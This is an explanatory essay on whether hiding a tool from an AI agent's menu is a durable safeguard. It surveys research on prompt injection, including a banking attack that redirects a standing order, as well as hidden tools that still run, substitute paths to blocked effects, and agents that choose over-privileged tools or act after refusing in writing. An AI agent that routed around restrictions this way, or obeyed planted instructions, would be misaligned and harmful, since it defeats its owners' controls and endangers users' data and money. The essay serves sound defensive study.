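# Whether hiding a dangerous action from an AI agent is a durable safeguard

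## What is hidden when an action is taken off an AI agent's menu?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. Companies use agents to answer customers, fix software and keep records. The model produces only text, so the program that runs the agent, called the host, carries out the actions. It does this through tools, which are functions such as "read a file" that the host runs when the agent requests them. At each step, the host gives the agent a list of tools, called the menu.

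Whoever writes an AI agent's menu can leave out the "delete database" tool if the agent must never delete a customer database. This is a simple case of capability control, which means making an AI safe by limiting what it can do rather than shaping what it wants. It is appealing because nobody has to know what the model wants or how well it follows instructions. But an agent with an editing tool could still make the database useless by overwriting every row. Whether hiding an action is a durable safeguard depends on how often such substitutes exist and how hard the agent, or someone steering it, looks for them.

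### The agent loop

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as models that act for a person by "repeatedly calling tools in a loop". Their example is a user who wants an agent to find mentions of some event in recent emails, summarize them and save the summary. That one request can set off an email search, several retrievals and a write to disk. The mechanics differ little between vendors. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling* both describe roughly this cycle:

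1. The host sends the model the conversation so far, together with the menu. Each entry on the menu gives a tool's name, a description and the arguments it takes.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a call, which is a structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
3. The host reads the call, runs the matching code and appends the result to the conversation.
4. The host sends the longer conversation back, and the cycle repeats until the model returns no further call.

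The model, according to Anthropic, "never runs anything on its own". The menu is also text. OpenAI inserts the tool definitions into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, where the model reads them. Taking a tool off the menu therefore deletes its description from the text the model reads. The tool's code, the account that code logs in with and the network connection it uses all remain unless someone removes them too.

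Results also come back to the model as text, including errors and refusals. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, read the source code of three hosts and found that a refusal reaches the model in the same form as an ordinary tool error. The model can tell only from the wording whether the call was stopped by a rule or by something else, such as a full disk.

### Telling, hiding, refusing and removing

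People who say that an agent "can't" do something may mean any of four restrictions.

| What the owner does | What happens if the agent calls the tool anyway | What stays possible |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent not to act | The host runs the tool | The action itself |
| Hides the action | Some hosts reject the name, others run the tool | Other ways to the same result, and on some hosts the action itself |
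| Refuses the call | The host returns a refusal as text | Calls that the rule does not match |
| Removes the authority | The call fails for want of a credential, an account or a route | The same action by anyone who still holds the authority, and other ways to the same result |

Telling an agent which tools it may use is the weakest of these safeguards. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested it with a registry of 507 tools and 200 tasks, each of which pushed a model toward a tool outside its remit, for instance through a user's claim to be the chief financial officer. Without guidance, three models picked a forbidden tool in 48.5 to 68.5% of tasks. A written list of permitted tools, with all others banned, cut the rate to 4% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37% for Qwen 2.5 7B. These are small models, and the set-up forced them to call a tool rather than decline, so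 a good current agent would probably do better. Still, no model's rate fell to zero, and there is reason not to expect that it would. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that training a model never to do something gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and that the probability varies with the input and context.

Reading what a model writes about its own conduct can't replace monitoring its tool calls. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compared the two and found that, under prompts encouraging tool use, GPT-5.2 still carried out the forbidden action in 79.3% of the cases where it refused in writing.

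In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule that names a whole tool removes it from the model's view. Anthropic writes that "Claude never sees it". Uppala's experiment also hid the forbidden tools in one condition, and the rate of forbidden choices there was 0%. The design guaranteed this result, since the models had to choose from a list that left those tools out. But hiding tools did not always make the models stop. Uppala also posed 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy, this time letting the models decline. With the forbidden tools hidden, Llama still called some tool for 71 of the requests, while Haiku did so for one.

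A hidden tool may still run. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a widely used standard for connecting models to outside services, makes listing tools and calling a tool separate requests, so a server can leave a tool off the list without blocking calls to it. The US government's National Vulnerability Database published such a case in June 2026, *CVE-2026-46519 Detail* (2026). The server let agents manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and had settings meant to limit agents to read-only or non-destructive operations. Those settings only removed tools from the list. Anyone who knew a removed tool's name could call it and the server would run it, which made the control "effectively cosmetic" until version 3.6.0 fixed the flaw.

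An agent can try to call a tool even if the tool's name is hidden from it. Uppala points out that a model may guess the name or copy it from text that an attacker planted, and so checks permissions a second time when the call arrives. *Agentao* (2026), a design for a host program, also separates visibility from permission and relies on the permission check as the boundary. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. LlamaIndex answers a call to an unregistered name with a "tool not found" message, so an agent cannot use a tool that nobody registered. But none of the three checks by default whether the agent may make a particular call, with its particular amount or recipient. Unless a developer adds that check, an agent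 that is given a tool can use it in any way the tool allows.

Refusing at least partly closes that gap. The tool stays visible, and the host inspects each call before running it. The host can therefore set finer rules than hiding allows, such as permitting small refunds and blocking large ones. But the agent still knows that the action exists and learns that it is forbidden. In *Mind the GAP*, this kind of enforcement cut the rate of protected data leaks by 6 to 31 percentage points across six models, yet the models attempted the forbidden calls about as often as before. (The study could have missed a deterrent effect smaller than about 10 points.) A refusal also covers only what the rule describes. Anthropic warns that a rule on shell commands, the typed commands that operate a computer, matches the usual way of writing a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

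Removing authority means taking away the access the agent's host needs to carry out an action. If the host has no password for the payment system, a payment call fails however the agent words it. A refusal can leave that access in place. For example, a file rule in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents stops the agent's own file tools from writing to a protected folder, but a script that the agent runs can still write there. Anthropic directs developers who need stronger protection to the operating system's enforcement. Even when authority is removed from the host, it usually still exists somewhere else. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, note that the actor choosing an action, the user who asked for the task, the program holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may be four different parties. Taking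 a credential from one of them doesn't remove those held by the others.

### Effects, paths and reach

Owners hide actions, but they mostly care about what happens in the world. Lian and colleagues distinguish effects from paths. An effect is a change that a rule is meant to prevent or allow, such as a document becoming readable outside an organization. A path is an action, or a sequence of actions, that produces an effect. Moving a file into a shared folder, copying it there and writing out its contents afresh are three paths to the same effect. The host checks paths, even though the policy is about the effect.

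An agent's reach is the set of all effects it can bring about with its permitted actions, either directly or through others, including programs that react to what it writes and people who read what it sends. Removing an action from the menu cannot enlarge the agent's reach, but it might not shrink it either. An effect drops out only if every path to it runs through the removed action.

The number of tools on a menu is therefore a poor guide to what the agent can do. One tool that runs arbitrary commands can allow more than twenty narrow ones. Anthropic cautions that limiting an agent's web-fetching tool to approved sites does not cut off network access if the agent can also run shell commands. Even a narrow tool can send many kinds of content to many places. A tool's presence on the menu determines whether the agent can form a call to it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of agents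 that disclose data without permission, argues that the tool's presence does not determine whether the agent may send a given piece of data to a given recipient for a given purpose.

### Who might look for another path

The mildest threat is a slip, in which nobody means harm but the agent misreads the task or picks the wrong tool. Even then, an agent trying to be helpful may treat a missing or failing tool as an obstacle and find another way to the same effect. Lian and colleagues assumed honest users, honest tools and a correct policy, yet agents sometimes produced a refused effect by another permitted route.

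In prompt injection, an adversary plants instructions in content that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to redirect what the agent does. It is hard to rule out because agents are supposed to pick up instructions as they go. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, an agent asked to summarize one software issue may find that the issue depends on a second one and sensibly summarize both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Surapani and colleagues describe injection as a case where text with no authority of its own borrows the authority of the person the agent works for.

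In the third case, the agent itself seeks a power it lacks, perhaps because that power would make its task easier or because training gave it a goal its makers did not intend. It needs no help from an outsider, because it reads the menu and every tool result and can spend a long task testing what the remaining tools do.

The cause of a dangerous call hardly matters to a check on individual calls. Mellafe Zuvic observes that an injected instruction and a hidden flaw planted in the model's weights both end in a proposed call, and the same rule can stop either one. The cause matters more for hiding, which has to keep the agent from the effect as well as the action. Its success depends a good deal on who is searching for other paths to that effect and how well they search.

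### The argument for hiding

The case for the safeguard fits in three premises.

1. The dangerous effect requires action A.
2. A is not on the menu.
3. The agent can do only what is on the menu.

So the agent cannot cause the effect.

"Requires" in premise 1 can be read in two ways. It may mean only that someone must perform A, just as opening a safe requires someone to turn the key, but not necessarily the person who wants it open. On that reading the conclusion does not follow, because the agent might get others to perform A. The argument is valid only on the second reading, that the agent itself must perform A, which makes premise 1 a large claim about every tool, program and person within the agent's reach.

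A single alternative path makes premise 1 false. A colleague can create one without changing the agent, by connecting two programs after someone has written the menu.

Premise 2 fails when the menu differs from what the developer intended. The Model Context Protocol lets a server's tool list change over time and vary with the credentials sent with a request. OpenAI offers a search tool that lets a model find and load more tools during a task. A developer can also misread a setting, such as the "allowed tools" list in Anthropic's toolkit, which approves the listed tools in advance but leaves unlisted tools available.

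Premise 3 fails if the host runs a hidden tool when an agent calls it by name, as the Kubernetes server did. A permitted tool that executes arbitrary code also weakens the premise, because the menu then includes nearly anything a computer can do.

A safeguard is durable if it stays effective when the agent becomes more capable, when its surroundings change, or when it tries many times. A more capable agent may find an existing path to the action, and a change in the surroundings may add a path or lengthen the menu. Repeated attempts most weaken restrictions that only make an action unlikely. In Uppala's experiment, the best result under written instructions was a forbidden call in 4% of adversarial tasks. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one forbidden call in fifty would be 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. An agent can't select a hidden action from the menu however often it tries,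 but each attempt gives it another chance to discover that one of the premises behind the safeguard is false.

For example, a small museum might employ an agent to look after its records. The agent can read records, write notes, mail a newsletter and message staff. It has no "publish record" action, because some records name donors who gave on condition of confidentiality, and the museum wants to keep those records from becoming visible outside. Every night, a program that maintains the museum's website copies the notes marked "ready". The staff read the agent's messages and can publish records themselves. Premise 2 is easy to check by reading the four entries on the agent's menu. Premise 1 also depends on the nightly program and the staff, which are not on the menu.

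## What does a shorter menu protect against?

The museum's choice to leave "publish record" off the menu follows the principle of least privilege, one of the oldest rules in computer security. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gives the classic statement of it. A program or person should have only the permissions that its current task needs. An agent that looks after records doesn't need to publish them, so it shouldn't be able to.

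The rule limits damage without anyone having to predict the cause. If the museum's agent misreads a request, a planted email fools it, or training left it with some odd goal, it still can't do more harm than its four tools allow. They may allow more than they appear to, because the nightly program copies notes to the website, but adding a fifth tool that publishes directly could only increase the possible harm.

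Removing an action also means that safety doesn't depend on the model's judgment about when to use it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarize an email and doesn't need tools that send, forward or delete messages. If the agent has those tools while it reads an attacker's email, the user's safety depends on the model refusing to follow the email's instructions. If the tools are absent from the menu and the host won't run them, the model can't send anything even if the email fools it.

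Models sometimes mishandle dangerous requests when they have the tools to carry them out. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested six models ten times each with a user who made an ordinary support request and then demanded the deletion of some accounts, claiming that a manager had approved it verbally. A model behaved safely if it deleted nothing and either refused or passed the request to someone else. This happened in 58.3% of trials when every tool was on one list, and in 100% when the session gave the models only the support role's tools. The study comes from the company that makes the role system, and it used a simulated version that blocked calls to other tools as well as hiding them, so it tests hiding and blocking together.

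### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

A fixed menu is awkward for an agent that sometimes needs a dangerous tool. Iyer and Suresh Babu's Risk-Aware Causal Gating computes a new menu at every step and includes a risky tool only if the task needs it next and a trusted source has authorized it.

The host keeps a set of established facts, called the state, such as the name of an email's sender. Each tool comes with a contract, which lists:

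- a description of the tool
- the facts it requires before it can run
- the facts it adds to the state
- its cost, which is 1 for every tool in the experiments
- its risk level: low for reading and searching, medium for reversible changes such as moving a file, and high for actions that are irreversible, visible to outsiders or move money
- its authorization variables, which are facts such as "recipient confirmed" that the state must contain before a medium- or high-risk tool may appear

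At each step, the system searches for a sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the goal. It gives each sequence a score and picks the lowest:

score = total cost + λ × total risk penalty

The penalty is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high. The owner sets λ based on how long a detour they will accept to avoid a risk. At the default of λ = 2, one high-risk tool adds 8 to the score, so the search chooses a safe route even if it is seven steps longer.

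The system then takes the tools that could run next on the chosen route and removes any risky one whose authorization variables are missing from the state. If no tools remain, it shows the lowest-risk tool that could supply a missing authorization, such as one that asks the user to confirm a recipient. If no such tool exists, it offers no risky action and asks a person to step in.

This protection depends on where the authorization comes from. If an email's text could set "recipient confirmed", an attacker would write an email that did so. The design therefore lets only trusted tools, such as user confirmations and system checks, set authorization variables, and never tools that copy or summarize outside content.

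Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget and send the reply. The state starts with a mail folder and Dana's name. The agent searches for the email, reads it, drafts an answer and sends it. The "send email" tool is high-risk and requires "recipient confirmed", so it is off the menu at the start, when an accidental or injected call would do the most harm. Reading the email establishes the recipient, and the tool appears once the draft is ready. If the user had asked only for a summary, the route would have been to search, read and summarize, and "send email" would never have appeared because it doesn't lead to that goal.

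In the benchmark, the tool that reads an email sets both "recipient confirmed" and "deletion approved", which looks fragile. Iyer and Suresh Babu stipulate that the tool takes these facts from verified metadata or an explicit user action, never from the message's text. A real email tool would have to keep those sources separate from the text. It is also hard to see how reading a message could establish that the user wants it deleted.

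### The experiment and its zero

Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the method on a simulated set of 100 tools for calendars, email and files. Of the 182 tasks, 102 were ordinary and 80 made a risky tool tempting before anyone had authorized it. They attacked the agent by planting instructions in the emails and files it read, using three wordings for each of the 80 tempting tasks, which gave 240 trials per method. The main comparison used a scripted agent rather than a language model. This agent was a worst case because it followed a planted instruction whenever the target tool was on the menu.

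| What the menu shows | Risky tools visible per step | Injection success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tools whose required facts are present | 1.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Next tools on a route to the goal (causal filtering) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| The same, with gating at λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Shortening the menu did not help by itself. Keyword matching hid about nine in ten of the risky tools but stopped none of the attacks, because the tool the attacker wanted was still on the menu. An owner who cuts a menu from 100 tools to ten just to tidy it may gain no safety.

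Iyer and Suresh Babu then replaced the scripted agent with seven hosted models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, on the 80 tempting tasks. They compared only causal filtering and gating, again with 240 attacks per method for each model. Every model called the attacker's tool in 25% of trials under causal filtering and in none under gating, and every model finished the tasks that needed a risky action.

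Seven models of very different sizes all had the same rate of 0.25. That rate comes from the design of the tasks and reflects the menu much more than the models. Of the 80 tasks, 20 had a dangerous shortcut to the goal, and causal filtering put that shortcut on the menu. The test also forced the models to call a tool where the service allowed it, so they may have had little else to choose on those 20 tasks.

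The finding of zero successful injections also follows from the design of the trials. An injection counted as successful only if the agent called the targeted tool, and no agent can call an absent tool if the host enforces the menu, however persuasive the planted text. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge this and treat it as the point of the method. The trials do confirm that the software removes the right tool at the right moment, and that the tasks can still be finished. They provide very little evidence about other paths to the same effect, because nobody counted those. If an attacker had got a document out of the company through a tool other than the targeted one, the attack would have been recorded as a failure.

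On a host that runs hidden tools, as the Kubernetes server did, the same menus would have guaranteed nothing.

Iyer and Suresh Babu list further limits. Gating does not prevent:

- misuse of a risky tool after proper authorization
- bad arguments, such as the right tool with the wrong recipient
- misuse of low-risk tools, which need no authorization
- harm from a contract that labels a dangerous tool as safe
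- attacks that forge an authorization
- risk that arises only when harmless-looking tools run in sequence

In a forgery test where planted text could set the authorization variables, injection success under gating rose from 0.00 to 0.25, the same as with causal filtering.

These limits apply to the museum. "Write note" changes only an internal record and would get a low or medium label under any sensible scheme that rates tools one at a time. Its danger comes from the program that runs at night, which no contract for the note tool would mention.

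### AgentDojo's tool filter

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea of how well hiding works, because it is an independent benchmark whose tasks weren't written around that defense. It simulates workspace, Slack, travel and banking environments, and pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. One of the defenses tested was a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside content, the model picks the tools that the user's task requires and loses access to the rest, so an attacker's text arrives too late to influence the choice.

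With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the filter cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. The paper gives both 47.7% and 57.7% as the rate for the undefended agent under this kind of attack. The filter worked well because many of the users' tasks only required reading, while the attackers needed to write or send something.

In 17% of the test cases, the tools that the task needed were also enough for the attack. Limiting the tools can't help in these cases, because removing the ones the attack needs would also remove ones the task needs. Debenedetti and colleagues describe two other weaknesses. Sometimes the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read something. And an agent that keeps its context between tasks could carry a planted instruction into a later task where the tool the attack needs is available.

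In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same share by a different method. They checked which calls each defense would have allowed on the 97 AgentDojo tasks, without running an agent. For comparison, they included a perfect menu, containing exactly the tools in each task's reference solution. It still permitted every call needed for 99 of 609 attacks, or 16%. This result doesn't depend on a model, so better models won't change it. A model that always ignored planted text would make those 99 attacks harmless, but the menu would not have contributed to that protection.

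In their main example, a user asks a banking agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which means updating a standing order to 1,200. An attacker has planted text in the notice to make the agent update a different standing order, the user's Spotify subscription, so that the money goes to the attacker. Both calls use the same tool. A menu lists only tool names, so it has to allow both or neither.

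Rules about a tool call's arguments can separate attacks from legitimate uses of the same tool. When Sharma and colleagues wrote such rules from the benchmark's answer key, only 1 of the 609 attacks remained possible. Real defenses don't have the answer key, but the four that the researchers tested on all 609 attacks left between 16 and 46 possible, fewer than the perfect menu did, and all four can judge more than a tool's name.

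*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. The system divides tools into low-risk ones, which only read, and high-risk ones, which change something. While the agent proposes low-risk calls, it can use all the low-risk tools. If it proposes only high-risk calls, the menu shrinks to the tools it asked for. If it proposes both kinds, the high-risk calls have to wait. A second model then approves or rejects each high-risk call based on a summary of the task so far.

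On AgentDojo, with a later release of GPT-4o, this cut attack success from 24.3% to 2.3%, compared with 4.6% for the original tool filter in the same tests. The shorter menu does not account for all of AgenTRIM's result. If an attacker gets the agent to propose only a payment, the payment tool goes on its menu, leaving the second model to block the payment. When Betser and colleagues removed that model, more attacks succeeded.

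Most of the attacks that still worked used a permitted read-only tool. The attacker wanted the agent to visit a particular website, and the agent could do this with the tool for fetching web pages. The designers had classed reading as low-risk, but in these attacks the visit itself was the harm. This attack was tried in all 21 Slack tasks and succeeded about half the time, while only three to five of the other 600 or so attacks succeeded in a given run.

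### The cost in blocked work

Applying least privilege requires knowing which actions a task needs. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the ideal as the minimal set of actions that the user's request requires, but acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance. Whoever writes the menu may therefore include actions that an attack can use, or leave out actions that the agent needs to do its job.

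In tests by Betser and colleagues, the AgentDojo filter lowered the completion rate for tasks with no attack under way from 71.1% to 62.8%. Completion fell from 80.8% to 66.2% in the Slack environment but rose from 74% to 78% in travel. AgenTRIM raised the overall rate to 77.1%, perhaps because its running summary kept the agent from repeating itself. It also cost about twice as much and took 1.8 times as long to run. As the researchers labeled more tools high-risk in AgenTRIM, fewer attacks succeeded, but the agent finished fewer tasks.

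Causal gating is similarly sensitive. With λ set to 0.5 instead of 2, the search settled on dangerous shortcuts that the gate then blocked, and half of the tasks that needed authorization failed. Injection success was zero at both settings, so an owner who watched only the security figures would not have noticed the failures.

A defense that blocks more ordinary work isn't reliably safer, either. Sharma and colleagues scored each defense by how much unneeded privilege it left open, giving more weight to more harmful calls. Two defenses, Progent and AC4A, scored almost the same when the same model wrote their rules. The agent completed 87.6% of ordinary tasks both with and without Progent, but AC4A reduced completion from 85.6% to 50.5%.

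Some models struggle with the procedure for getting tools. In the role-based system that Stettler and colleagues tested, the agent starts with a list of roles and has to load one before it can act. Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3, two of the weaker models in the study, often failed to finish this step, even on ordinary support tasks. Newer models would probably manage it. People also have to do the work of writing the rules, and *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that errors in such rules can break functions or create new vulnerabilities.

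The museum loses little by hiding the publishing tool. A person has to publish each record, which staff may well want to do anyway. An owner would lose much more by hiding the tool from an agent whose main job was publishing, and would have to hide it only some of the time or check each call instead.

### Slips, injection and capability-seeking

A short menu is a strong safeguard against slips. An agent that confuses "archive" with "delete" can't delete anything if the delete tool isn't there, and it isn't looking for a way around the restriction. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* that an agent can still pick a needlessly powerful tool from those on the menu. Agents often did this in tests on the ToolPrivBench benchmark. The obvious remedy is to hide the more powerful tool too, provided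 the weaker one works.

Hiding tools helps protect against prompt injection, but how much depends on the agent's job. It works best when the agent only needs to read and the attacker needs it to write. In AgentDojo, about one in six attacks needed only the tools required for the user's own task. That share could be higher in practice, because the benchmark's attackers had fixed goals, while a real attacker who knew which tools were available could choose a goal those tools can achieve. Agents that send messages or move money as part of their work also need checks on the arguments in their tool calls.

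These experiments offer almost no evidence about an agent that seeks a capability of its own accord. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action beyond what the request requires, which would cover such an agent. But they assume that agents escalate only when adversarial input prompts them, so their defense's 0% attack success rate applies to attacks by outsiders. The scripted agent in the gating experiment obeyed planted instructions and never looked for a substitute when the tool was missing. Hiding "publish record" would stop a capability-seeking agent at the museum from publishing in a single call, but none of these experiments was designed to test whether it would then try to publish through the notes or the staff.

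## Would an agent look for another way to the same result?

Removing "publish record" from the museum agent's list of actions doesn't change the requests that made publishing useful. If a curator asks the agent to get a record in front of visitors by Friday, publishing is still the best way to do it, and the agent may use the closest alternative it can find.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a website about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), explains why an agent might look for another way to the same result. Suppose an AI ranks X first among its options because of the result X brings. Its programmers dislike X and add a penalty for it. Everything else about the ranking stays the same, so the top option may well become X′, the one most like X that doesn't trigger the penalty.

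In Arbital's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. It tells jokes and takes out the garbage until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers penalize that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalize every psychoactive drug, and it plans a separate machine to administer the heroin, then considers paying humans to do it, then an advertising campaign. When the programmers add a penalty, the AI's new best option looks fine until the AI can consider more options. Then the best one resembles the original bad option and falls just outside the penalty.

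Something similar happened in the early 1980s with Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a wargame. The rules made each fleet hold some ships back from battle to carry fuel. Eurisko's design used warships for this, and they could trade places with damaged ships at the front. The organizers changed the rules to slow these swaps, but the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new design had a damaged ship sink itself so it wouldn't make the fleet less agile.

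Arbital expects the problem under three conditions:

1. The AI chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search that would favor X′ for the same reason it favored X.
2. The domain is rich, meaning that there are too many options near X for anyone to be sure of having described them all.
3. People can't specify exactly what they value in that domain.

Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition. If a player must avoid the center, anyone can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them plays the same role. Chess is far too large to check this way, but it doesn't meet the third condition, because a program can recognize checkmate exactly and nobody has to keep correcting its definition of a good result.

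The museum's four tools allow an enormous number of different actions, far more than tic-tac-toe, because "write note", the newsletter and the messages to staff all accept any text. The third condition probably holds too. If the museum could define "confidential information becomes visible outside" exactly enough for a program to test every change for it, the host could block the effect directly and the menu would matter much less.

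Arbital recommends limiting an AI to categories of strategies that people have approved, instead of allowing everything that isn't banned. A menu limits an agent to approved tools but not to approved strategies, because one tool can serve many strategies, including some that the agent's owner would have banned if they had thought of them.

### Christiano's reply and learning from patches

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the page's comments that the argument was basically sound but mostly counted against one way of building AI. He doubted that anyone would build a system to maximize some quantity and then rule out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because that approach "looks totally doomed". In his view, people who want something they can't define explicitly would have to build a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. According to the reply to Christiano,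 the disagreement was over whether advanced agents will maximize anything at all over a rich set of options. Christiano had in mind agents that do what an overseer would approve of. The reply predicted that such agents would turn out to maximize something too, once somebody worked out the details.

Today's language-model agents seem to fit Christiano's view, since nobody writes a utility function for them. But a user's task can act much like one during a session, and Arbital's first condition requires only a search, which an agent carries out when it tries one tool after another. People also still write the kind of patch Christiano expected them to avoid. Lian and colleagues collected public policy files for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, and found that 437 of the 468 rules against shell commands matched a particular command or pattern. The author of one such policy reported that an earlier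 version had let through 94 of 145 attempts to get around it.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, suggested treating patches as examples. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and its owner forbids breaking white vases. Then it breaks a blue one, and the owner forbids that too. A robot that generalized from the two bans could conclude that it shouldn't break vases of any color. Armstrong hoped that enough varied patches would let an AI work out restrictions that nobody had written, but worried that it might learn to manipulate people instead.

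The method works best when the intended rule is also the simplest one that fits the examples, as with the vases. Otherwise, it can fail badly. For example, if people reward an AI by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may fit the data better than any rule about what they meant to reward.

Hiding an action gives the agent no examples to learn from. If a host refuses to publish a record and explains that the donor asked for confidentiality, a well-trained agent might conclude that it shouldn't expose the donor's name in some other way either. An agent that never sees a publishing tool may not know there is anything to protect.

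### Why many goals give a reason to gain means

The nearest unblocked strategy concerns one result, but there is also a broader argument that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same things, including money, computing power and access. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that harmless goals don't make an AI harmless, and that intelligent systems must be designed carefully to keep them from behaving badly. Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It would play better with more computing power, and with money for books and tutors, so this goal gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro summarized the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): if more resources help you play better chess, "then you should try to get more resources".

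Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals would raise the chance of achieving many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even a modest final goal may not limit how far an agent pursues them. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check its count, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about to do so.

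Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people fill out tax returns without having a drive to do so, because it avoids trouble that would interfere with other things they want. An agent could seek a password for a similar reason, without any feeling about power.

Bostrom also noted that an agent may not bother with resources that aren't worth the effort of acquiring, and that one with good expert advice may have little use for more knowledge of its own. He added that the thesis implies an agent will pursue certain means, but not which specific actions it will take to get them. Someone writing an agent's menu of actions may therefore have good reason to expect a search for substitutes and still not know which substitutes to remove.

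The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions the thesis in the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, which uses decision theory to analyze an agent whose basic desires are picked at random. Gallow concluded that the odds of such an agent choosing to promote its own survival or acquire resources are no better than even. One objection is that some of the draft's models involve a single choice, whereas the thesis is about getting into a better position for later choices. What a random agent would want matters less when the safeguard is hiding an action, because companies give their agents tasks. If a task calls for the effect that the owner has tried to prevent, the agent has a reason to look for a way to produce it, whether or not the thesis is true.

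### An agent with no use for outside power

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design meant to remove an agent's reason for taking a dangerous action as well as its opportunity. The agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), learns to choose actions that earn it reward. It runs on a computer in a sealed room and prints text on a screen for a human operator, who types replies and enters the rewards. The operator can leave at any time, but pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

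BoMAI is myopic in that it values only the rewards of the current episode. At step j of an episode with m steps, numbered from 0, it tries to maximize the expected value of

r(j) + r(j+1) + … + r(m−1)

where r(j) is the reward at step j. Nothing it prints can affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then that sum is fixed. Money or influence outside the room can't raise it. BoMAI would therefore have no reason to seek them, even if it saw exactly how to get them.

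This works only if the agent believes it, and BoMAI has to learn its beliefs. Cohen and colleagues point out that two theories would fit its experience equally well: that its reward is the number the operator enters, or that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. An agent that held the second theory might try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, they start a process that alters the stored number.

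To steer BoMAI away from that theory, Cohen and colleagues penalize memory use. Each candidate model of the world gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory the model may use to predict events during an episode. With β at 0.5, ten extra cells of memory divide a model's starting weight by 1,024. A model that tracks the outside world as well as the room should need more memory and therefore have a lower weight than one that treats the outside as frozen until the door opens.

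On that assumption, they prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer. The guarantee concerns the long run, and the follow-up paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal arguments about what happens before then. The algorithm is far from practical because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

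BoMAI is an exception to the idea that any capable agent will seek power, but few owners could copy its design. The museum wants its agent to send newsletters and change records, so the agent's work must affect things outside any box. BoMAI would also still search for whatever earns reward inside the room. This gives it a reason to produce answers that convince the operator, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from wrong ones.

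### Stronger tools than the task needs

Theory can't settle how often current agents look for substitutes. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents pick needlessly powerful tools. For example, an agent could answer a question about a calendar with a tool that reads only the calendar, or with one that also opens the user's emails and files.

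Each of the 544 scenarios offers six tools, three with low privileges and three with high ones. Two language models and then human reviewers confirmed that any of the six can complete the task. The agent has up to five turns. The researchers also made low-privilege tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. They counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a high-privilege tool before it had tried every low-privilege one.

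Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Most models were more likely to choose tools that gave them administrator rights or skipped an approval step than tools that affected more people or systems than the task required.

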